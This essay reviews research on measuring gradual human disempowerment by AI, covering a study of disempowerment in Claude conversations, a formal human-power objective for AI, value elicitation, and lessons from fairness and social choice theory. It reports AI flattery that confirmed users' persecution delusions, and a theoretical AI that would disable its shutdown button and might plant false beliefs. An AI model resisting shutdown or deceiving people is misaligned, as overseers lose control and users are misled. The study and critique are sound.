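Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring gradual disempowerment as one way to respond to it. In May 2025 one of them, Raymond Douglas, published a list of research projects that included the main open questions about measurement. These were which features of the world show how much influence people have, how to measure or forecast those features, and how a set of indicators should allow for things that matter but are hard to measure. Douglas said measurement was the project he most wished he could do himself, though he was making no effort to do it.

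He didn't name specific indicators. The share of national income that goes to workers is an obvious candidate, since the gradual disempowerment argument depends on firms no longer needing people's work. But it also illustrates Douglas's warning about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A government that wanted to raise workers' share of income could require companies to keep paying staff who no longer produce or decide anything. The figure would look healthy while AI systems ran the companies. Douglas adds that governments may have their own incentives to reduce human influence, so the bodies best placed to collect the figures might not want them to be informative.

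*Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports that by late 2025 three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the market for business access to large language models. When many institutions rely on a few similar models, they are more likely to make the same mistakes at the same time. The 88% figure measures how concentrated the market is, but not whether people could overrule the models or do without them.

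Another difficulty is that institutions also influence what people want. In a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of X, switching on the platform's algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they switched back to a chronological feed. An indicator of how often people get what they vote for would miss this influence, because their votes would have changed too. Douglas similarly argues that democracies need both good constitutions and citizens who want to keep them.

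He would therefore like a formal theory of what he calls a "friendly Leviathan", a civilization strong enough to keep order but not so strong that it dominates its members. The theory might extend game theory to agents made up of other agents, such as a state made up of citizens. It should explain, for example, why the US Constitution doesn't lead to centralized power. Douglas expects this to be extremely hard, and his best guess is that people will have to wait for trustworthy AI systems to work it out. Waiting would be risky if people needed the theory to keep control of those systems.

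### Disempowerment in individual conversations

The most detailed measurements concern individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from about a week in December 2025. The lead authors worked at Anthropic, and Douglas and Duvenaud were co-authors.

Under one definition, people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could falsely persuade them that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy ahead of nature against their own values, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't reflect what they think.

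Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, on a scale from none to severe, because a transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written.

| What the AI may distort | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
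|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Actual harm could also be more common than the last column suggests, because people who act on bad advice may never realize it or come back to complain. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

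When users' beliefs were at risk, the AI more often agreed with something the user already believed than made up a falsehood. In some conversations, it agreed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user. Other users sent AI-written messages to partners or family and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Developers have used such ratings to train models, which could reinforce the harmful behaviour. The share of rated conversations with this potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell why, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

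The classifier was another Claude model. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a severe case rated moderate still counts as a success.

The study measures individuals partly because privacy rules limited the researchers to single transcripts. Better data would not remove this limit, because the study's definition of disempowerment deliberately leaves out how much power a person has over the world. A prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values isn't disempowered by this definition. If AI-run institutions ignored everybody, and everybody understood this and acted on their own values, the study's method would detect no disempowerment.

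Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two might be connected. Teams of people and AIs may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. If this happens often enough, it could gradually move the economy and culture away from what people want. The conversations can't show whether that is happening.

### Human power as an objective for AI

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed that AI systems should aim directly at preserving and increasing human power. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), revised the theory and based more of it on explicit axioms. Their AI tries to keep many possible goals within everyone's reach. It needs a model of how the world works and of how people with various goals would behave, but it doesn't try to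 learn what anyone wants.

A goal is a set of situations that someone might want, such as living by the sea. The person's capability for that goal, *C*, is 1 once they have attained it. Until then, *C* is the expected value of *C* at the next step, multiplied by a discount γ slightly below 1. In effect, *C* is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. If γ is 0.9 and someone has a 50% chance of attaining the goal in exactly two steps, *C* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41.

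The person's individual power adds up these capabilities over all possible goals:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ.

The axioms require ζ to be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Ignoring delay, someone certain to attain whichever of eight goals they choose has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Each additional bit doubles the number of options. Squaring *C* makes unreliable options count for less. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes each attainable with 50% probability, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

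Power for a whole group at one moment is

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*),

with one term in the sum for each person. Most of this formula follows from a few axioms:

- Only individuals' power matters, and it doesn't matter who has it.
- People whose power is the same in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher.
- Adding an all-powerful person to the group doesn't change *P*.
- Discounting everyone's capabilities by the same factor, as a delay would, doesn't change which situation ranks higher.
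- Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises *P*, as long as the weaker person doesn't overtake the stronger.

The second axiom implies that *P* depends on a sum of one term per person. A common delay reduces everyone's *I* by the same number of bits, and the ranking stays the same only if the terms are linear or exponential in *I*. The term for an all-powerful person has to vanish, which leaves 2 raised to a negative multiple of *I*. The outer logarithm comes from a further axiom, that a single person's power over two unconnected parts of life should add up.

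The axioms allow any value of ξ above zero. A higher value gives more protection to people with little power, and the 2025 paper chose ξ = 1. With two people, this gives:

| First person's power | Second person's power | *P* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 2 |
| 2 bits | 4 bits | 1.68 |
| 1 bit | 5 bits | 0.91 |
| 1 bit | 100 bits | Just under 1 |

The total is six bits in each of the first three rows, but *P* falls as the split becomes less equal. If the first person stays at 1 bit, no gain to the second can raise *P* above 1, so an AI has to help the weaker person to raise it further.

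Heitzig and Potham also chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last yes-or-no choice. If two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can make up for reducing the other to zero. But gains to two or more other people can make up for it. When three people have 1 bit each, *P* is −0.58. If the AI takes one person's bit and raises the other two to 3 bits each, *P* rises to −0.32.

Under the general condition in the 2026 paper, ξ must be at least log₂(*k* + 1) to protect one person's last bit against gains to *k* others who start with 1 bit. In a world of 8 billion people, that means a ξ of about 33. An AI with that setting would let everyone else fall from 32 options to four to raise the worst-off person from 0 bits to 0.1, which is barely any choice. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights. It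 therefore seems hard to find one value of ξ that respects those rights and also gives sensible weight to everybody else.

The long-term objective combines the values of *P* over time:

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−η*P*))^ρ].

Here *t* is the time from now, γ is the AI's own discount, and E is the average over possible futures. The parameters η and ρ penalize unevenness over time and uncertainty. With both set to 1 and no discount, a *P* of 2 now and 2 later gives *L* = 1, while 1 now and 3 later gives only 0.68. Heitzig and Potham chose these penalties, since the axioms would also permit an AI that was indifferent to unevenness or uncertainty, or preferred them.

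The AI chooses actions at random, favoring those with higher long-term value, rather than always picking the highest, because the formula may leave out something important about power. At one plausible setting, an action worth one bit more is 32 times as likely to be chosen.

### What such an AI would do

Heitzig and Potham worked out how the AI would behave in several simple models with one person. It would limit the person's options, because people make mistakes when they have too many. If someone is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one, their power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options and falls to 1.5 bits with 100. Empowerment, an older measure that robotics researchers introduced in 2005, ignores such mistakes and would favour as many options as possible.

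The AI would also sometimes ask people to confirm an order. If a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, their capability rises from 0.89 without confirmation to 0.96 with one confirmation. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, because the added delay outweighs the benefit of another check.

The results on switching the AI off are more worrying. In most cases, the AI would let a person pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because destroying it would permanently take away its help. It might also disable the pause button if the person would lose a lot of power while it was paused. So the more people depended on the AI, the less likely it would be to let them stop it. This is awkward for a theory partly motivated by concern about gradual disempowerment. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it may break down or turn against people at some point,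 which would give it a reason to keep them from depending on it.

Heitzig and Potham also expect, but haven't proved, that the AI would usually divide resources equally and follow helpful social norms. They think it might, however, give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would lead them to cooperate less and attain fewer of their goals. They say it isn't clear whether this is undesirable, since it would happen only when it increased human power by their measure. Many people would see deception on that scale as a loss of control in itself.

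So far the only experiment is a small one from the 2025 paper. A simulated robot shared a grid with one simulated person, who was behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is a good demonstration that the robot can help without guessing a goal. But with only one person, there was no inequality to reduce or conflict to settle, so the experiment didn't test the formula for combining different people's power. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham plan to test the approach further in a follow-up.

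### Does it measure collective control?

Because *P* depends only on each person's individual power, it can fail to measure people's ability to decide something together. Suppose 1,001 citizens vote on two possible laws. If the AI assumes that each of the other citizens is equally likely to favour either law, a citizen has about a 51.3% chance of getting the law she wants. If a machine replaced the vote with a coin toss, her chance would be 50%. By this measure she would lose almost nothing, although the citizens together would lose all control over the law. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could instead measure groups' power to attain shared goals, but they base their results on individual power.

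The measure also treats every possible goal as equally important. Because it adds together power over unconnected choices, doubling the number of breakfast cereals would make up for losing the choice of whether to emigrate. Whoever draws up the list of goals could reduce this problem, but only by deciding what matters to people, which the method was supposed to avoid.

Another problem is that the formula, taken literally, ranks a world higher if it has fewer people. One person with 3 bits gives a *P* of 3, while two such people give 2, because everyone who isn't all-powerful adds to the sum inside the logarithm. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics, and with who counts as human, when anyone applies the approach on a very large scale.

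### Describing what people value

By contrast, a group of more than 30 researchers wants AI systems to know much more about what people care about. Their paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), proposes aligning AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time, since intent alignment alone doesn't make institutions serve people. They think much of the problem comes from institutions losing information about what people value. For example, someone joins a social network for meaningful connection, but the recommendation system records this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue.

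Economists usually represent what people want as preferences, which rank their options. A ranking doesn't show whether someone keeps scrolling because they enjoy it or because they can't stop. AI developers often write values down as plain text instead, such as an instruction to be helpful, but that instruction doesn't specify whether helping a student includes giving them take-home exam answers. Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which would also record why something matters to people and how it relates to their other values. These models should distinguish lasting values from impulses and social pressure, represent values that people hold together, and give guidance in new situations.

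Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method developed by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some people who began by citing the Bible ended up describing values such as giving the girl a chance to consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. The researchers combine these judgements into a network, from which an algorithm picks the values the group considers wisest.

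In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win, which is impressive for such a divisive subject. But the interview may change what people say they value. For some believers, obeying scripture is the value itself, and a method that turns it into a wish for good mentors is arguably not neutral. Edelman and colleagues admit that their approach assumes a view of what can count as a value. They say it leaves open which values people should hold, but the two questions are hard to separate in a case like this.

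They suggest several uses in institutions. For example, an AI intermediary could negotiate for thousands of consumers and pay a fitness company for its members' lasting vitality rather than for their subscriptions. That would change how the company makes money, but someone would still have to measure vitality in a way the company couldn't manipulate.

AI representatives could also negotiate for citizens when events move too fast for a vote. If a company's AI rushed through permits for a project that would displace many people, a representative that understood those people's values could object in time. However, a representative that correctly predicts what citizens would decide is still deciding for them, and they may struggle to redirect it if they can't follow what it does. Edelman and colleagues list democratic legitimacy at such speeds as an open question. They also describe thick models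 as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

### Finding out what drives an institution's decisions

People don't form their values alone. In *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, Sarkar and Faik (2026) object to methods that reduce social values to individual values. They want to know which institutions shaped decisions such as who rated an AI system's answers and which principles it has to follow.

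They borrow the idea of institutional logics from organization studies. A logic is, roughly, the set of assumptions that makes a decision seem reasonable in a certain kind of institution. In a market, for example, a decision seems reasonable if it is profitable, and in a profession if it is based on expertise. The other main kinds of institution are the family, community, religion, state and corporation.

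An analyst first identifies the logics behind an organization's decisions, through interviews or by counting phrases such as "return on investment" in its documents. The analyst then judges whether a secondary logic has real influence by checking whether it lasts, whether it affects the organization's core practices, and whether there is a credible way to settle conflicts. If it does, Sarkar and Faik call the combination "hybrid". Their example is a restaurant that employs disadvantaged young people under a government programme but also has to stay in business. If a company uses the language of ethics but makes its decisions based on profit, the ethical logic is "hijacked".

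The analyst then considers how the AI system might change the field that adopts it, and how the organization responds to outside pressure. In a university, tenure and professors' control over the curriculum may keep commercial thinking out of academic decisions. Without such barriers, a system built to save money could strengthen the university's existing commercial side. Finally, the analyst links each logic to likely harms, such as surveillance by a state or insecure jobs in a market.

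Sarkar and Faik illustrate their framework with an imaginary university that buys an AI tutoring system. The university publicly describes the system as a complement to human tutors, but its internal plans mention savings on graduate students' labour. The vendor controls most of the important design decisions. Sarkar and Faik nevertheless classify the mix of professional and market logic as hybrid, partly because the contract is long. A long contract shows that the arrangement will last, but it doesn't show that professional standards limit what the university does. The gap between the university's public statements and its internal plans looks more like hijacking. Their classification is debatable even though they invented the case, so analysts may well disagree about real ones.

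Still, these questions reveal factors that a measure of individual power would miss, such as the vendor's control over the system and its future price. In the example, graduate students object to losing work and to the use of their past tutoring conversations as training data, and the university doesn't act on their objections. The method identifies this as an unresolved conflict, but it can't express how much influence the students had before the university bought the system, or how much they have left.

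## What carries over from fairness to collective control

Researchers have connected fairness with AI alignment since at least 2018, when Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* called fairness and bias in machine learning "fundamentally alignment problems". In both, a designer has to turn a complex human goal into something a machine can optimize, and part of the goal gets lost. The paper compared this to writing a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't mention hurricanes, but people understand that the farmer needn't deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop. Courts and shared customs fill the gap, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI systems that could draw on laws and norms in a similar way.

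*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) applies the label more carefully, counting biased models as misaligned to the extent that we don't want models to discriminate. An employer who wanted to discriminate could have a perfectly obedient AI that treated applicants unfairly. Gabriel and Ghazavi therefore used the term "social value misalignment" for biased algorithms in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021). They noted that most alignment research deals with one person and one machine, and argued that aligning AI with a society requires principles that the people affected would widely endorse.

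*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) draws a more pessimistic lesson from fairness. Researchers who tried to remove gender stereotypes from a language model's word representations deleted the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Somebody had to judge that the first was a stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning. If people can disagree about such a narrow target, they will disagree much more about "human values". Großmann also cites Selbst and colleagues' argument that nobody can understand a technical component apart from the society around it, and concludes that alignment is not a property a developer can verify in a model once and for all.

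A measure of collective control would at least describe a society instead of a model. But Großmann expects the same problem to recur at each level, because well-behaved parts can form a badly behaved whole. In one cited study, teams of AI agents were better at achieving business goals than single agents built from the same kind of models, but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that no such study has shown that the agents were fully aligned individually, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

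None of these authors compares fairness with collective control point by point, and nobody else seems to have, so the comparisons below are inferences from the evidence on each.

### Where the two goals differ

Chouldechova could check COMPAS against thousands of defendants because courts make the same kind of decision repeatedly and the police record who is arrested again. A society's change of direction is slow and happens only once, though some parts of the process do repeat. Agencies handle thousands of permits and benefit claims, so a researcher could count how often officials overrule an AI recommendation, or how often an appeal changes the result. These counts would be useful but hard to interpret, since an official who never overrules the software may have lost control of it or may simply agree with it. Decisions such as going to war or rewriting a constitution happen too rarely to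 study this way.

Comparison groups are also harder to find. Researchers could compare Kentucky judges before and after a reform, and one county with another. Countries and agencies will adopt AI at different speeds, which should allow similar comparisons for a while, but these will get less reliable as AI spreads. A country that keeps its human officials still has to compete with countries that don't, and if it loses business to them, its citizens may lose influence too. A researcher who treated that country as unaffected would then underestimate AI's effect.

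The legal difference may matter most. Fairness researchers inherited civil rights law, which specified the groups to protect and allowed the government to sue Meta. The law also filled gaps in the formulas, much as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe for contracts. For example, an employer can defend a test that fails the four-fifths rule. Laws protect some pieces of collective control, such as the rights to vote and to challenge an official decision, but nobody can sue over society as a whole becoming less responsive to people. Courts would therefore fill fewer gaps in a formula for collective control, and the formula itself would have to get more right.

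A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff. The job applicants over 40 who joined the case against Workday can each say which jobs they applied for. Gradual disempowerment would affect nearly everyone, perhaps by too little at a time for anyone to notice. People who lose their work to AI are easier to identify, but they may mainly want jobs or money, and a government could compensate them without giving anybody more influence. On the other hand, people who expected to lose from fairness measures opposed them. Nearly everyone has an interest in staying in control, so a campaign for it could attract much broader support.

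Errors in fairness are also easier to correct, at least in the rules themselves. A court can't return the months a defendant spent in jail, but it can treat the next defendant differently. When Obermeyer and colleagues found that a health-care algorithm was predicting the wrong thing, they could change what it predicted. If people lost collective control, they could lose the ability to make such changes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. That is a sensible way to treat a fairness measure. It is riskier for an AI that pursues human power as its objective, because Heitzig and Potham found that in most cases such an AI would disable a button that destroys it.

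All these differences are smaller inside a single agency or company, which makes many similar decisions, has identifiable clients and can usually change its rules. Formal work on human control probably has its best chance of succeeding there. Whether it would help society as a whole depends on whether human control of each organization adds up to human control of society, which Großmann doubts.

### The five traps and the measure of human power

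Heitzig and Potham's measure is the most fully developed formula for human power, so it is a good test of whether the conceptual critique of fairness carries over. They don't discuss Selbst and colleagues' five traps, so the application here, in the recommended reverse order, is again an inference.

**Solutionism.** An AI that managed the balance of power among people would itself be very powerful. A legislature worried about losing control could instead require a human official to approve every refusal of benefits, or stop any one company from supplying most of the government's software. Neither rule needs a formula. Both could still fail if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, competition puts whoever keeps people involved at a disadvantage. It would then help to have a way to detect the failure, which is a better argument for using the formula to check on institutions than for making it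 an AI's goal.

**The ripple effect.** A new system can change how people behave, so the model of human behaviour matters a great deal. Heitzig and Potham assume that people act partly from habit and partly by imperfect calculation, and they treat each person's beliefs about what others will do as a fixed input. But strikes and protests grow because those beliefs change. A worker who expects to be alone stays at her desk, but she may walk out once she expects a hundred others to join her. A detailed enough world model could include a rally that changes what people expect, but somebody would have to specify that effect. Otherwise, the AI would underestimate what people can do together. Jedlička similarly complains that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance.

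The formula gives priority to whoever has the least power, so people or groups may also try to appear weaker than they are to get more help. This is harder than lying on the COMPAS questionnaire because the AI estimates power from its own model and doesn't ask people what they want, but a wealthy family could still hide its assets.

**Formalism.** Heitzig and Potham defined goals as conditions of the world, partly because an AI could derive them from what a language model already represents, without data about any particular person. Such goals don't easily capture *how* a condition comes about. Outcomes alone likewise can't show whether an employer fired someone illegally. The measure can distinguish a law that citizens pass from an identical one that a machine imposes only if the world model records where the law came from and the list of goals includes making the decision oneself. A designer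 could add both, but would have to think of them first.

The result also depends on how finely someone divides the goals. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in voting. Suppose 52% of a group would rather eat at a Chinese restaurant than an Indian one. If the ballot lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, someone who can be sure of getting into either restaurant has 1 bit of power. If the list of goals separates the two floors, the same person has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, even though the available restaurants are the same.

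Heitzig and Potham rejected the most fragile version, which treats every final state of the world as its own goal, partly because it would behave badly whenever someone made the world model more detailed. They use broader events as goals instead. But someone still has to decide which differences between events matter, just as individual fairness requires someone to decide which applicants are alike.

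**Portability.** Habits and social norms enter the formula through the model of behaviour, and they vary from place to place. Suppose custom discourages women in a town from running for mayor, and the AI's model has people act from habit 90% of the time. A woman who wants to be mayor then runs only 10% of the time. Even if she were certain to win whenever she ran, her capability for that goal would be 0.1, which is squared and adds 0.01 to the sum used to calculate her power. The same goal adds 1 for a man not held back by custom. The AI would gain very little by removing a legal barrier to her candidacy. It would gain much more by weakening the custom, which many people would welcome in this case, but it would then be deciding which of a society's customs should survive. A model fitted to a town without the custom would not include this problem at all.

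**Framing.** The world model has one AI and a given group of people, and it can include other AI systems only as part of the environment. But gradual disempowerment is expected to come from competition among many companies and governments. If one company's AI follows the formula and keeps people in charge, a rival that automates the same work can still take its customers. Human power may then fall even while the first company's AI does as well as it can by the formula. Unless a law made the rival use the formula too, any guarantee would cover one AI's choices, not the result for society. The company that owns the AI could also retrain it with a different objective.

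A larger model could fill many of these gaps, as it could with fairness, but each addition would be harder to check here. Stevenson had court records showing how judges respond to risk scores, but no similar record exists of how populations respond when a machine manages their power.

### Are there impossibility theorems here too?

Nobody seems to have proved an equivalent of the 2016 fairness theorems for collective control. The nearest results come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer, Heitzig and colleagues want AI developers to use this theory when people disagree about how an AI should behave.

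Its best-known result is Arrow's theorem, from 1951. Suppose a group wants a rule for combining its members' rankings of three or more options. Arrow asked for four things:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- It produces a complete group ranking that doesn't go round in a circle.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.

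Arrow proved that the only rules with all these properties are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the same person's preferences. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters that shows how much the outcome can depend on the rule.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
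| 2 | C | B | A |

Before anyone can measure whether a society gets what its people want, someone has to choose a rule for deciding what that is, because different rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. In an example with 23 voters, majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10), and C to A (15 to 8). The Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, picks C with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff first eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and then A beats B. Ranked pairs, a third method, ignores the narrowest majority, A over B, and picks B.

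Another theorem, Amartya Sen's "liberal paradox", concerns the boundary between individual and collective control. It shows that giving individuals the final say over some matters can conflict with other reasonable demands. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) discusses this paradox. Suppose a clinic has one appointment with an AI doctor. Ann distrusts AI doctors and would most like nobody to go, but she would rather go herself than send gullible Ben. Ben would most like Ann to go and lose her suspicion, but he would rather go himself than waste the appointment.

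Suppose the options are that Ann goes, Ben goes, or nobody goes. Letting Ann decide for herself rules out "Ann goes", because she prefers "nobody goes", and letting Ben decide for himself rules out "nobody goes", because he prefers "Ben goes". But both of them prefer "Ann goes" to "Ben goes", so respecting their unanimous preference as well as their rights rules out every option. An AI that tried to protect everyone's personal choices and also do whatever everyone agreed on would sometimes have to give up one of the two.

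Like the fairness results, these theorems show that reasonable demands conflict and somebody has to choose between them. But the fairness conflict is about predictions for a particular population, so a statistician can calculate its size, and more accurate predictions usually reduce it. Arrow's theorem is about rules for combining preferences, and shows that every rule except dictatorship breaks one of the conditions for some possible set of preferences. A society whose members mostly agreed might never have those preferences, but a society that did have them couldn't escape the problem by learning everyone's ranking more accurately.

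According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual way around Arrow's theorem is to drop its last condition and let the choice between A and B depend partly on other options. Another is to find out how strongly people feel, which rankings don't show. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when developers ask each person to compare only one pair of answers, an even split could come from a population that hardly cares or from two camps with strong and opposite views. Under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons is enough to tell these populations apart. Developers who ask for only one lack information, like the bank that never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

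Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to Heitzig and Potham's measure, because the measure compares how much power people have and doesn't combine their wishes. Arrow's problem returns when people must use their power to decide something together, including which goals to put on the list. The measure also has its own conflict, between protecting one person's last yes-or-no choice and giving sensible weight to everyone else. Like the fairness conflict, this one can be calculated for a given population.

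Baum and Slavkovik argue that combining people's views makes moral choices less visible but doesn't avoid them. Somebody still has to decide whose views count, how to record them and which rule to use. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, found it difficult to define the society whose views an AI should follow. Small children, for example, will live with today's decisions the longest but can't easily state their preferences. Baum and Slavkovik want the assumptions stated openly so that others can challenge and revise them, but they don't conclude that developers should stop combining people's views. Fairness definitions have also been most useful for opening assumptions to challenge and revision.

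### Three readings of the precedent

Fairness went from a few papers on data mining to a large research field in about ten years, which gives some reason for optimism about collective control. Scandals helped, and *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) mentions high-profile investigations by civil society groups as one cause of the growing interest. Investigations of AI-run institutions could similarly increase interest in collective control. A better reason for optimism is that formal work on fairness exposed choices people hadn't known they were making, such as using the cost of health care to represent the need for it.

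Social choice researchers have already started to do this for AI. Developers often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer and fitting a single score to the replies. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, this method ranks answers by a version of the Borda count, which favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. The chatbots' users never chose that rule. Halpern and colleagues also describe a proof that a score restricted to a weighted sum of an answer's features can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other.

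Heitzig and Potham similarly discovered on paper that their AI might resist being switched off, which is much less harmful than discovering it in practice. On this reading, a formula can be useful even if it is wrong, as long as people find out before they rely on it. There are also constructive results, such as *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024), which adapts voting methods to choose one course of action for people with different goals.

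The same history can be read as a warning, because the measurable part of fairness often replaced the goal. Meta could meet its targets without giving more people access to housing adverts, and New York employers could comply with the audit law whatever their results were. This can happen without bad motives, because a project that fits a laboratory's existing methods is easier to finish. Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024), in *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, interviewed computer scientists who work on fairness. The computer scientists did some socially oriented and interdisciplinary work, but conditions in their organizations limited how much they could do.

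Researchers studying collective control would also be tempted to study chatbots instead of governments. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, warn against confusing a policy ideal, such as preventing gradual disempowerment, with a property of a model. In their example, training chatbots to flatter users less could protect people from delusions and help them think for themselves. It could also give AI companies more power to override what users believe, and a falling flattery score would look like progress in both cases.

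A bad measure of control could also do more damage than a bad measure of fairness, because powerful people would have more reason to manipulate it. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) points out that if AI systems follow society's combined values, anyone who can change those values can change what the systems do. A measure of how well institutions satisfy the public's wishes could then rise while the public lost control of its own wishes.

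A third reading is that fairness is a poor guide to collective control. Fairness research grew because companies feared lawsuits, reporters could find victims and researchers could download court records. If collective control has none of these advantages, that growth is little reason for hope. The field's disappointments may not carry over either. Risk scores had little lasting effect in Kentucky because judges kept the authority to ignore them. But people would lose collective control precisely when officials no longer had the authority to ignore such systems.

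On the points compared above, protecting the ozone layer looks more like collective control than fairness does. Everyone depends on a single atmosphere, and there was no second Earth for comparison, yet governments acted together. But scientists could measure ozone directly, and governments had specific chemicals to ban. Collective control has no equivalent of either, so replacing fairness with ozone as the precedent doesn't help much.

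### The facts behind the disagreement

Researchers could investigate some of this disagreement empirically. The optimistic view assumes that control within separate institutions adds up to collective control. A partial test would compare agencies that use AI in similar ways but differ in how easily staff and citizens can overrule it. If the agencies that are easier to overrule also respond more when public opinion changes, local measures of control would be worth collecting. If they don't, a country could score well on these measures in every agency and still be losing collective control.

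The warning depends on what people would have done without the measure. Fairness metrics displaced better remedies only if researchers and regulators would otherwise have worked on them. Laufer and colleagues found that at one conference, work on accountability grew every year alongside work on fairness, which is mild evidence against displacement there. Nobody knows what the companies that adopted fairness metrics would have done instead. Some might have accepted stricter rules, and others might have done nothing.

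It also matters whether anyone with the power to force a change would act on a bad result. In the fairness cases, Broward County carried on as before after ProPublica's findings, while Meta rebuilt part of its advertising system after the government sued. With collective control, the government may be one of the institutions becoming less responsive, in which case it would have to enforce the standard against itself. Courts and legislatures sometimes enforce standards against other parts of the state, but they would have to remain independent of the systems they were judging.

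The last unknown is how much time researchers have. Fairness researchers took about ten years to build a field, and several more to learn that a fairer score may not lead to fairer decisions. If the loss of human control takes many decades, researchers can make similar mistakes in measuring human power and still correct them. If it takes only a few years, governments may not have time to replace the first measure they adopt.
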